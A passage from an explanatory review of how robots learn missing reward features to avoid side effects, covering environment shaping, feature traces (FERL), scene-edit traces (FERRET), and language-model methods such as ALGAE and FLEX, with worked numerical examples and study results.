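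Mistaking a careless push for evidence of a missing feature had worse consequences once the robot could ask for help. The 2020 robot would only learn too little from the push, but the 2021 robot would ask the person for several traces of a concept that might not exist. Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable for a deliberate push but not for an accidental bump.

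A robot can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a missing feature because one it already has happens to fit. In another of the 2020 scenarios, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded from one of these that people cared about the laptop. Other people went straight past the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. In a home, a robot with a feature for distance from the wall might decide that its owner likes boxes near walls, because the path around a rug in the middle of the room runs beside a wall. The robot would then keep the rug clean, but would no longer do so if someone moved the rug to the wall.

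Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more varied input, since a wrong explanation is less likely to fit all of it. Watching the same choice repeatedly could also help. In the example with the two routes, someone choosing at random would take the detour about half the time, so five detours in a row would have a 1 in 32 chance. Consistent detours therefore suggest that the owner has a reason. The threshold on β does not detect this, because the estimate of β is zero both for an owner who takes each route half the time and for one who always avoids the rug.

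A similar check could work for severity labels. The robot could ask about the same cell of the rug several times, without telling the annotator that the question is a repeat. A careless annotator's answers would vary, while someone responding to the rug would keep answering "severe".

### Changing the room instead of the model

A person who knows that the robot is about to dirty the rug could simply cover it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's environment shaping is a procedure for choosing such changes, and it doesn't require the robot to learn anything about side effects:

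1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the person sample trajectories.
2. The person estimates the penalty for side effects and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the person chooses the most useful change to the room.
4. The robot plans again. If it can't finish the task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another.

The usefulness of a change is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the change, measured in the same units. In the box-pushing simulation, each push over the rug has a penalty of 5. Removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell, and covering it costs 0.2. Suppose the robot's route includes three pushes over a nine-cell rug, for a penalty of 15. Covering the rug has a usefulness of 15 − 1.8 = 13.2 and removing it has a usefulness of 15 − 3.6 = 11.4, so the person should cover it.

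The missing feature is an advantage here, because covering the rug with a sheet can't affect the robot's plan if its model doesn't include the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change policy-preserving, and prove that a change is policy-preserving if it alters only features that the robot's policy doesn't depend on. The robot then needs no slack. Moving the rug off the robot's path also preserves the policy, but the sheet would still protect the rug if the robot later took another path. Blocking access to the rug may force the robot to take a detour.

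The researchers tested 24 possible changes in the box-pushing simulation. After observing at most five of the robot's trajectories, the simulated person could choose a change that prevented every side effect, including those that had been unavoidable in the original room. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback did worse, but the comparison put feedback at a disadvantage because the researchers had set the slack to zero, which made the robot discard any new plan that took longer.

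The driving simulation is a fairer test because Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed a slack of 25%. The possible changes included lowering speed limits and filling potholes. After ten observed trajectories, shaping prevented all side effects when the simulated person could evaluate every change, and reduced them when they could evaluate only four. Feedback still failed. The researchers attribute this to the car's limited features, since its state contained only its location.

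One change to the environment can also help many robots. Filling a pothole costs 2, the same as the penalty for driving fast through a shallow pothole once. Filling it therefore gains nothing for a single trip but is worthwhile if ten cars use the road. In simulations with up to 300 cars, shaping the environment reduced side effects substantially. With few cars, feedback sometimes worked about as well, but someone had to supervise each car separately.

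In the survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 64% of those who would lay a protective sheet for a household robot would also pay $10 for it. They make up just under half of all household respondents. For the car, 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. The survey didn't test whether people could choose a good change, which the researchers left to future work.

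Shaping also depends on conditions that many homes won't meet. Someone has to notice the damage, predict the robot's behaviour from a few trajectories, and have the skill and authority to rearrange the room. The method assumes that the robot repeats one task, because a permanent change could obstruct its other tasks or cause new side effects. A sheet that protects the rug from boxes might get caught in the wheels of a robot vacuum cleaner. Unless the robot can treat the sheet as evidence of what its owner cares about, it will still push a box across the uncovered rug in the next room.

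## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

A sheet protects one rug, but to protect every rug, the robot needs a feature for rugs in its model. Designers usually write such features by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) warns that a representative set is hard to design, and that a poor set can misrepresent what users want or stop the robot doing its task properly. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2021 and extended in 2022, lets users add the missing feature themselves.

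The main example is again a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop, which a spill could damage. This time the robot can sense where its hand and the laptop are, but its reward doesn't depend on the distance between them. FERL builds the new feature from the robot's raw state, the full list of positions and orientations it measures, so traces couldn't teach the robot to keep away from a laptop it couldn't sense.

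### Why not ask people for numbers?

A feature φ assigns each state s a number φ(s), which is high where a concept applies strongly and near zero where it doesn't apply. For "close to the laptop", φ is highest when the hand is directly above the laptop. In the experiments, it fell to zero 30 centimetres to the side.

Bobu and colleagues reject the obvious way to teach φ, which is to ask the annotator for its value in many states and fit a function to the answers. They reject it because the robot would need a very large number of answers and because people are notoriously unreliable at quantifying their preferences.

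Many answers would also be wasted. If the hand can reach any point within 90 centimetres of the laptop, the zone that matters covers only a ninth of that area. Of 90 random states, about 80 would have a value of zero, and only about ten would help the robot learn how the value changes near the laptop.

Comparisons are easier to get right than numbers. An annotator who gives inconsistent numbers would still rarely misjudge which of two positions is closer to the laptop. FERL uses only comparisons, and it collects many of them in one movement.

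### What a feature trace is

To give a feature trace, the annotator moves the robot from a state where the concept applies strongly to one where it doesn't. They can guide a small robot by hand, or use a remote control or a simulator for a larger one. For the laptop, they place the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and lead it away until the distance seems comfortable. The robot records the states it passes through, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and makes two assumptions about them:

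- The feature's value never rises along the trace, so φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j.
- Every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest.

Where the annotator stops therefore matters as much as where they start. Someone who stops 50 centimetres from the laptop teaches a larger zone than someone who stops at 30.

The second assumption is too strict for some concepts. One feature in the experiments has a high value above either of two objects and a lower, nonzero value in the gap between them, so a trace that starts in the gap doesn't start at the highest value. In such cases the annotator can give a percentage for the start or end of the trace, such as 50% for a start where the concept half applies. The annotator does have to supply numbers this way, but only one or two per trace.

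People won't meet either assumption perfectly. Even the researchers' own traces satisfied them only approximately, and most of the resulting features were still good.

### How ten traces become 1,900 comparisons

The robot can pair each state in a trace with every later one, because the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 20 states gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 1,900.

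All 1,900 pairs follow from the 190 comparisons between neighbouring states, 19 in each of the ten traces. If the first state ranks above the second and the second above the third, the first must rank above the third, so the other 1,710 pairs are not independent labels. If the robot recorded its position twice as often, each trace would have 40 states and ten traces would give 7,800 pairs, but the annotator would do no more work and the robot would learn little more.

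One mistake can also put many pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the annotator starts slightly to one side of the laptop, and the hand moves towards the middle for the first five states before turning away. All ten pairs among those five states are then in the wrong order, and so are some pairs that match one of them with a later state.

The number of pairs is also a poor guide to how much of the space the traces cover. If all ten traces move left from the laptop, the robot has 1,900 pairs but no information about the right-hand side. Bobu and colleagues note that recording the same trace ten times is no different from recording it once, and they recommend leading the hand away in several directions and from several heights.

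### The training loss

The robot represents the feature with a small neural network that takes in the raw state and returns φ(s). It trains the network by minimising a loss with two terms.

The first term teaches the network the order of states within each trace. For a state s and a later state s′, the network's values give a probability that s ranks higher:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

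L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), summed over all ordered pairs.

If φ(s) = 0.8 and φ(s′) = 0.3, the probability is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the values were swapped, the pair would add 0.97. Training therefore raises the values of earlier states relative to later ones.

This term never compares states from different traces. Suppose one trace starts just above the keyboard and another starts half a metre higher. The network could assign values that fall from 1 to 0.6 along the first trace and from 0.4 to 0 along the second. Every pair within a trace would be in the right order, but the end of the first trace, where the hand is well away from the laptop, would get a higher value than the start of the second, where the hand is directly above it.

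The second term prevents this by encouraging all starts to have the same value, and all ends to have the same value:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], summed over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends.

A pair adds the least to the loss, 1.39, when its two values are equal, which makes both probabilities one half. If the values differ by 1, it adds 1.63. If the annotator has given a start a value of 50%, the robot adds half of the feature's range to the start's predicted value before comparing, so that it matches a start given 100%.

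The total loss is:

L = L_ord + λL_equiv

Ten traces give 1,900 ordered pairs but only 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends. With so few of these, training could produce a feature that gives the starts, or the ends, very different values. Bobu and colleagues compensate by repeating each of the 90 pairs five times in the training data and setting λ to 10. They also tried penalising the squared difference between the values, but this gave worse results.

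Finally, the robot rescales the feature's values to a standard range. Without this step, a feature with large values would count for more than one with small values even if both had the same weight.

The loss depends on the order of the states in each trace and on the trace's start and end. It has no target for the values in between, so the annotator cannot directly control how steeply the feature falls as the hand moves away.

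### From a feature to a penalty

A feature trace teaches the robot what a concept is. The robot has to learn separately how much the concept matters to the annotator.

The cost of a trajectory ζ is still θ · Φ(ζ), its feature totals Φ(ζ) weighted by θ. The new feature's weight starts at zero, so it does not affect the robot's plans at first.

For example, suppose the arm can take a direct path over the laptop or a detour around it. Its original features give the direct path a cost of 10 and the detour a cost of 14. The laptop feature sums to 6 along the direct path and 0 along the detour. If this feature has weight w, the total costs are 10 + 6w for the direct path and 14 for the detour. Right after the traces, w is 0, so the arm still carries the cup over the laptop, even if it has learned the feature perfectly. It takes the detour only when w is above two thirds.

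To set the weight from the correction that prompted the traces, the robot works out how its planned path ζ would have changed if the person's push had smoothly bent the path around the point of contact. It then compares this new path, ζ_H, with the original:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ))

The step size α controls how much the robot learns from one push. Bobu and colleagues change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier research found that correcting one feature at a time is easier for people. Just after a lesson, the most affected feature is the new one.

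Suppose the push lowers the laptop total from 6 to 4, and α is 0.25. The weight rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the direct path's cost to 13. This is still less than the detour's cost of 14, so the arm doesn't change its route. A second push of the same size raises the weight to 1 and the direct path's cost to 16, so the arm takes the detour.

The robot can't even tell from a trace whether the concept is good or bad. If the owner wanted the arm to work close to the laptop and pushed it that way, the laptop total would rise and the formula would give the feature a negative weight. The robot would then prefer paths near the laptop. (The 2022 paper calls θ · Φ(ζ) a reward, but the minus sign in its update fits a cost.)

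Once the weight w is positive, the planner adds a penalty of wφ(s) for each state to its other costs. This makes FERL a weighted-sum method that uses the owner's pushes to infer how heavily to weigh spills against detours, instead of having a designer choose.

The robot can also learn weights from demonstrations. In this version, which the 2022 paper adds, it starts with no features at all. The annotator teaches the features one at a time, then demonstrates the whole task. For each demonstration, the robot plans its own best path between the same two points. It then applies a similar update, using average feature totals:

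θ′ = θ − α(average Φ of the demonstrations − average Φ of the robot's paths)

If the laptop total averages 1 in the demonstrations and 5 in the robot's paths, the weight on the laptop feature rises. The robot plans again with the new weights and repeats the update, 50 times in the experiments.

When the two steps are separate, the second needs little data because the robot has to learn only one number per feature. If two owners agree on what "close to the laptop" means but differ in how much they worry about spills, they could use the same traces and give different corrections.

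According to Bobu and colleagues, the learned features work with any method that learns a reward from features, including comparisons and numerical ratings, so severity labels should work too. Once the robot has the laptop feature, it can link the label "severe" to states where the feature is high, and the labels no longer seem to contradict each other. The experiments used only corrections and demonstrations to set the weights, so they didn't test severity labels.

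### Teaching six features to a robot arm

The first experiments tested whether traces produce good features at all. Someone who knew how the algorithm worked guided a real arm with seven joints to teach it six features:

| Feature | What it measures | How the traces ran |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
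| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop somewhere new in the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Personal space | Closeness to a person, extending three times as far in front as to the side | From directly in front of the person outwards |
| Between objects | Being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them | Several kinds, some with percentages |

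The researchers collected 40 traces each for "moved laptop" and "between objects", and 20 for every other feature. They trained networks on random subsets of different sizes, with ten runs for each size. To measure the error, they compared the learned feature with the true one in 10,000 random states across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

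Errors generally fell as the number of traces grew, and the results depended less on which traces the robot received. With the largest sets of traces, errors were small and far below chance. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well, but more complex features needed more.

An untrained network is easy to beat, so the shapes of the learned features are better evidence. Bobu and colleagues plotted the features learned from ten traces, and most of these features closely resembled the true ones. The exception was "between objects", for which the robot learned the general shape but not the detail.

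The test with the moved laptop is the most relevant to side effects, because a penalty tied to fixed coordinates becomes wrong when someone moves the rug. If the laptop stays in one place during every trace, the robot cannot distinguish "near the laptop" from "near this part of the table". Moving the laptop between traces separates the two, but it takes the annotator more work.

In the main results, the researchers also helped the robot by giving its network only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. The raw state had 36 numbers: 27 coordinates for the joints and objects, and nine for the orientation of the hand. Training on all 36 made some features much worse, especially "personal space" and "moved laptop", because the network learned accidental correlations between the inputs.

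A user's robot would have to make this choice itself or ask. The researchers tested an automatic rule that uses half of the traces to train a trial network on each set of inputs, then keeps the set that does better on the other half. It chose correctly in about 85% of the experiments, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. Removing irrelevant inputs also helped with "between objects". When the network received only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, it learned the detail it had missed.

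### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. In deep IRL, a neural network learns the reward directly from the raw state, so nobody has to name or teach any features. But many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. If someone carries a cup around a laptop, they might be avoiding the laptop, or they might prefer curved paths.

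Feature traces also include states that good demonstrations leave out. A person who wants to protect the laptop won't demonstrate carrying a cup over it, but a feature trace starts with the cup above the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL on three tasks for the real arm. In each task, the robot already had the coffee feature and one other, but lacked a third. The missing feature was laptop in one task, table in another and personal space in the last. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and the other known feature. It gave no weight to the coffee feature, to test whether the robot could learn to ignore an irrelevant feature.

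The FERL robot received up to ten traces and used corrections to set the weights. The deep IRL robot received up to ten demonstrations, and its network also had access to the known features. The researchers chose varied demonstrations, including some that focused on the missing feature. They also gave deep IRL more raw data. Demonstrations averaged 61 states, while traces averaged 31 according to the 2022 paper and 39 according to the 2021 paper.

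FERL's reward was closer to the true one than deep IRL's for every amount of data, and it improved steadily with more traces. Deep IRL showed no such trend, and its results varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. When the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the paths planned with FERL's rewards scored significantly better on the true reward.

The comparison favours FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of separate features, which is the form FERL assumes. FERL would lose some of this advantage if an owner's preferences couldn't be separated in this way. Bobu and colleagues also accept that deep IRL might catch up with more demonstrations, though collecting them would burden the user further.

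The 2022 paper repeats the comparison for robots that start with no features, using rewards that depend on one, two or three features:

| Features in the true reward | Maximum data for FERL | Maximum data for deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces and 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
| Table, laptop and personal space | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |

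FERL's rewards were more accurate overall, but for the table feature alone, deep IRL learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and its paths were as good as FERL's. Across all three tasks, path quality didn't differ significantly between the methods. The difference became significant when the researchers left out the easiest task, a test they ran after seeing the first result. Teaching features separately therefore seems most useful when the robot has to balance several of them, and a robot that lacks only one simple feature may not need it.

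### The user study

All the traces in those experiments came from an expert. To test whether other people could teach features, the researchers recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus. Eleven were men, and all had a technical background. The study took place online because of the pandemic, and participants used a mouse to drag a simulated version of the arm.

Participants first received a video and a manual, then had a ten-minute practice session in which they gave ten traces for a feature based on distance from a person. The researchers showed them the learned feature and explained how they could have taught it better. The participants then gave ten traces for each of three features: table, laptop and personal space. They didn't see the results until they had finished all three.

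The novices' features were far better than those of an untrained network. They had somewhat larger errors than features the researchers had taught in the same simulator, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096). With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues don't claim that the novices matched the researchers.

The participants also knew exactly what to teach, because the researchers described each practice and test feature to them and showed them the practice feature's value in 10,000 states. In a home, the owner would have to work out the concept alone, perhaps just after stopping the robot from doing something they disliked. The study doesn't show how well people would teach a concept that only they have in mind.

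### How much effort the traces took

Each participant gave 40 traces in total, including the ten for practice. For a rough comparison with labels, suppose a trace takes 15 seconds. Ten traces would take two and a half minutes, while 500 yes-or-no answers at five seconds each would take over 40 minutes. This understates the time needed to teach with traces, because the robot still needs a correction or a demonstration to give the feature a weight, whereas the yes-or-no answers also teach it which states to penalise. The comparison also leaves out the time a person needs to learn to give a good trace.

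In a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, participants generally thought that the robot had learned the right features. There was weaker evidence that they found the teaching quick and undemanding. Several said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to give them with a mouse, and one thought that guiding the arm by hand would have been much easier. This is plausible, since a mouse moves in two dimensions and the arm in three, but the study had no group that used a real arm. Bobu and colleagues also warn that study participants may be inclined to give positive answers.

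People had some sense of how well they had taught. Those who did better than average on all three features found the teaching easier and were more confident, even before seeing the results, that the robot had learned correctly. Asking its owner whether a lesson went well might therefore give a robot useful information, though this is tentative because the study had so few participants.

### Planning with features taught by novices

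The researchers then tested whether the novices' features were good enough to learn a reward from. FERL learned the weights for these features from an expert's corrections or demonstrations, because the participants would have found it very difficult to give their own in the simulator. Deep IRL used only expert demonstrations on the real arm.

When the robot was missing one feature, FERL learned significantly more accurate rewards than deep IRL, even though deep IRL had better data. When the robot started with no features and had to combine those the novices had taught it, FERL had no reliable advantage.

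Bobu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noisy features, which they suggest may come from the difficulty of giving traces in a simulator. They expect clearer benefits when people can guide a real arm. But errors in features would matter with any interface, because the second step can change a feature's weight but not its shape. If a novice's laptop feature stays high on one side of the table where there is no laptop, a low weight leaves the real laptop unprotected and a high weight sends the arm on needless detours. A robot that lacks one feature can still rely on the accurate features its designers gave it, while a robot that starts with no features depends on the novice for its whole reward.

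## Where feature traces fall short and what has been added

A feature trace records where the arm went, and several concepts can fit the same movement. When an annotator leads the arm away from a laptop, the hand may also rise, the joints may bend differently, and the hand may get further from a cup beside the laptop. These all change steadily along the trace, so the robot could mistake any of them for the concept. Varied traces rule out some of the alternatives. For example, if half end high and half end low, height no longer fits. But as long as the cup stands beside the laptop, leading the hand away from the laptop also leads it away from the cup.

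### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) introduces FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), which lets the annotator move the laptop. FERRET replays the same robot motion while the annotator edits the scene, until the motion becomes acceptable. The edits form a trace, just as the arm's movements did. FERRET also accepts ordinary traces, which are still how the annotator teaches preferences about the robot's own motion, such as its speed or posture.

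Suppose the hand is 20 cm above the middle of the laptop, and a cup stands 10 cm to the right. The table uses horizontal distances to show what changes in each kind of trace.

| Quantity (cm) | Hand moves 40 cm left | Laptop moves 40 cm left |
|---|---|---|
| Hand to laptop | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| Hand to cup | 10 to 50 | 10 throughout |
| Height of hand | 20 to 35 | 20 throughout |
| Laptop to cup | 10 throughout | 10 to 50 |

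The ordinary trace fits three concepts: distance from the laptop, distance from the cup, and height. The scene edit rules out the last two because neither changed.

Ngui and colleagues conclude that only the object that moved can explain the edit. This identifies the object but not what matters about it. As the last row shows, the annotator might have wanted to separate the laptop from the cup, regardless of what the hand was doing. The laptop could also matter because it is a laptop, an electronic device or something fragile.

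Scene edits can also express preferences that arm movements cannot. If an owner wants the cup and the laptop kept apart on the table, moving an arm that holds neither of them doesn't change the distance between them. The edit is needed only for teaching, so the owner can put the laptop back afterwards, whereas a protective sheet has to stay in place.

### Two ways to describe a scene

The original method, FERL, gives its network one list of the robot's state and the positions of objects. To learn from a scene edit, the network has to infer that moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right. Ngui and colleagues tried two kinds of network that make this equivalence easier to learn.

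The relational model describes each object separately, relative to the hand. The description includes the object's direction and distance, its type, attributes such as "open", "fragile" or "hot", and the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. One small network g gives every object o a score based on its description r_o, and the model combines the scores:

φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r_o) / τ)), summed over the objects.

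The expression in brackets is a smooth version of the maximum. With τ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, scores of 2 and 0 combine to about 2.01, so one object is enough to make the feature high. The softplus function keeps the result above zero, and the model rescales it to between 0 and 1. Because the descriptions contain only relative positions, the network receives the same input whether the laptop moves or the hand moves the opposite way.

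The graph model has to learn such relations itself. Its nodes represent the hand and each object's centre and eight corners, and its edges hold their relative positions. In each round of calculation, every node updates its values using its neighbours' values. One version, Graph, runs two rounds, so objects can influence one another's values before the hand's node uses them. The other, SoftGraph, runs one round and limits the size of the position inputs, so that a large or distant object such as the table can't dominate.

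Only the two-round version of SoftGraph can represent a preference such as keeping an open cup away from a laptop on the table. The relational model represents each object only in relation to the hand, and one-round SoftGraph is limited to pairs in the same way. None of the three experiments tested such a preference, although preferences like this are one of the main reasons for using scene edits.

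### What the experiments found

All three experiments taught the robot to avoid a laptop. The researchers generated the traces themselves and trained each model with five random seeds for each number of traces. They ran no user study, so the results show what the models can learn from good traces, but not whether people would give such traces or prefer rearranging a scene to pushing an arm.

In the first experiment, every model learned the feature from ordinary traces, though Graph needed more of them. With scene edits, only the relational model learned a consistent feature. Both graph models marked a much wider area than they should have, which could send a robot on needless detours. FERL marked small areas directly above the laptop but failed to learn the feature's values. Ngui and colleagues think this happened because FERL's input lacked information about the scene. That input does include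 the positions of objects, so the difficulty may have been learning to compare them with the hand's position.

The second experiment placed a harmless cup next to the laptop. With ordinary traces, no model learned that the laptop was what mattered, and all gave high values to the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood. With scene edits, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one, but the graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL couldn't connect the feature to the laptop. This is the best evidence for scene edits, because the same relational model failed without them and succeeded with them.

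### Concepts that depend on an attribute

In the third experiment, the robot should avoid a laptop only when it carries an open cup. Ordinary traces are poorly suited to teaching this because a cup normally stays open or closed for a whole trace, so the order of the states contains no information about whether the cup is open. FERL also assumes by default that every trace starts at the feature's highest value, which would make a closed cup above the laptop as bad as an open one.

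Ngui and colleagues gave ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The training loss for the "no preference" traces pushes the model to give every state in a trace the same value. FERL has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. Graph and SoftGraph came close to zero error for the closed cup, so the researchers cautiously suggest that graph models learn more easily from attributes. A designer would therefore have to choose between the relational model, which did best with scene edits, and the graph models, which did best with the closed cup.

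This experiment didn't use scene edits, so any improvement came from the attribute inputs and the "no preference" traces. The researchers specified the attributes by hand, and if they had left out "open", FERRET would have had the same problem as FERL.

Other attributes vary by degree. A robot can pass close to a cold stove but should keep further away as the stove heats up. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) start with an existing feature, such as distance from the stove, and learn a second function that adjusts that feature's value according to the rest of the state. When the stove is off, the resulting "calibrated feature" should have the same value at 10 cm as at a metre.

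To teach a calibrated feature, the annotator compares two states and picks the one that better respects that feature, or says they are equivalent. When the feature is distance from a laptop, the annotator might prefer a state with an empty mug near the laptop to one with a full mug there. Unlike the states in a single trace, the two states can differ in how full the mug is.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators. Their method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the baselines to learn an equally accurate reward. But that count excludes an earlier stage, in which every method received 100 comparisons, or 300 when three features depended on context. If a baseline needed 100 more comparisons after the first 100, and the new method needed 10, the totals would be 200 and 110. The full tenfold reduction applies only to later tasks that reuse the calibrated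 features.

Twelve people then taught the robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove, depending on the utensil's sharpness and the stove's heat. Their ratings of the learned features improved between 25 and 50 comparisons and levelled off between 50 and 100. Six of the 12 had broadly the same preference about distance from a person and the other six had five different ones, so a designer who built in the most common preference would have been wrong for half the participants.

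In the simulations, some calibrated features still changed with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The researchers blame random comparisons, which can miss important parts of the state space, and suggest collecting more data within a single context, using something like feature traces.

### Traces through states the robot should avoid

To teach a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop, the annotator first has to put the cup above the laptop. Using an empty cup makes this safe, but it won't work if the concept depends on the cup being full. There is no such easy substitute when teaching a robot to keep a knife away from a person.

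*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) replaces the real arm with a virtual one that the annotator sees through a headset. Annotators can turn individual joints, or drag a sphere attached to the hand while the software works out how the rest of the arm should follow. This helps when the real arm is too stiff for some people to push, or senses force only at the hand. Annotators also don't have to use a mouse, which frustrated some participants in FERL's user study.

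The researchers used FERL to teach a virtual robot arm and a physical one to stay near the table, avoid a laptop and keep away from a person, and they report comparable results for the two. They placed a coloured column above the virtual laptop to help the annotator see where the laptop feature applied. A home user teaching a new concept would have no such guide unless someone had already worked out where the concept applies.

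FERRET uses a similar headset system, which also makes scenes easier to edit. An annotator can replace an empty cup with a full one without pouring anything.

### Learning from raw sensor data

The methods described so far assume that the positions of objects are known. A real robot often has to work from a point cloud, a set of points measured by a depth camera, and one object may partly hide another. A network that learns a concept directly from point clouds needs thousands of labels, far more than one person could be expected to give.

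Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, reduce the number of labels by using a simulator that knows every object's exact position:

1. The simulator shows the annotator pairs of objects, and the annotator labels each scene 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes.
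3. The small network labels 80,000 new simulated scenes.
4. A larger network learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes, using the labels from step 3.

The robot then needs only the larger network and its camera.

The researchers tested nine spatial concepts, including "near", "above" and "upright", using labels supplied by a program. After 500 labels, the larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained directly on labelled point clouds eventually reached about 70% for the three simplest concepts but did no better than chance on the other six, which depend on the object's shape, such as which way up a mug should be.

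An expert could label 100 scenes in two minutes. Arranging 100 scenes by hand took ten minutes, long enough to label about 500, but for most concepts the robot learned more from each arranged scene. For example, random scenes rarely show one object above another, but a person can arrange as many positive examples as the robot needs. When learning from labels, the robot can recover some of this advantage by slightly changing scenes already labelled as positive and asking for labels on the new versions.

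Learning was also faster for all nine concepts with answers to three simple questions: whether the concept involves only one object, whether relative or absolute positions matter, and whether size matters. The answers let the robot discard irrelevant inputs before training, which the researchers had done by hand in the main FERL results.

Random mistakes in 1% to 10% of the labels did limited damage, but mistakes in 25% made the concepts much worse. A consistent misunderstanding could do more harm than random errors, because the small network would repeat it across 80,000 scenes. The researchers acknowledge that random errors may be a poor model of human error, and they didn't test concepts taught by real people. An accuracy of 80% may also be too low for a penalty, since a robot that misjudges one scene in five could damage things regularly.

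Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, for labelling. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the model proposes statements such as "the patty is cooked" and labels them true, false or unknown from images. It labels many statements in one query to save time, although separate queries would probably be more accurate. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a language model lists concepts relevant to the task, and a vision-language model marks which are present in each image. This removes manual labelling, but a list drawn from the task description is likely to omit side effects for the same reason designers do.

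### Letting a language model propose the feature

A person's behaviour gives a language model more information than a task description does. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a model both a person's demonstration and the best path under the robot's current reward. The model names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to calculate it. The robot then relearns its reward weights from the demonstrations, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the person's.

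Their method, ALGAE, needs no traces or labels for the new feature. But in the simulations, the test for "close enough" used the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues say the user would be the ideal judge.

A person can also say what went wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits the robot's features in response to a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It adds a feature for distance from the laptop, generalises it to other electronics, and removes features that the language model considers irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

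In seven simulated grid scenarios, the researchers scored each method from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when the robot needed one more feature but 0.59 when it needed to generalise one it already had. With a simulated arm, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections. Giving those corrections is much less work than giving ten traces, though this comparison leaves out the work of giving demonstrations.

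Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. When the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. But the researchers chose the preferences that participants taught, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the path the robot should have taken.

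The preferences were also ones that most people share. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the researchers say that it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if an owner wants the robot to stay away from a worthless-looking bowl because it was a grandparent's, FLEX might remove the feature that protects the bowl. A feature trace doesn't depend on the model's common sense, so it may remain useful for unusual concepts.

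FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX uses the sentence to identify which features matter, but not to set their weights.

Language models can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, as well as the number of traces. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one to identify which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant to an instruction. During training, the reward network is penalised if changing an irrelevant number changes its output. In simulation, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that gave the network only the instruction.

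With clear instructions, the model missed none of the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of those it selected were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions, such as "stay away", it missed about 9%, and nearly half of its selections were irrelevant. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path let a model work out the full instruction in 76.4% of cases. Hwang and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting the numbers judged irrelevant, because a number deleted by mistake would become a permanent missing feature.

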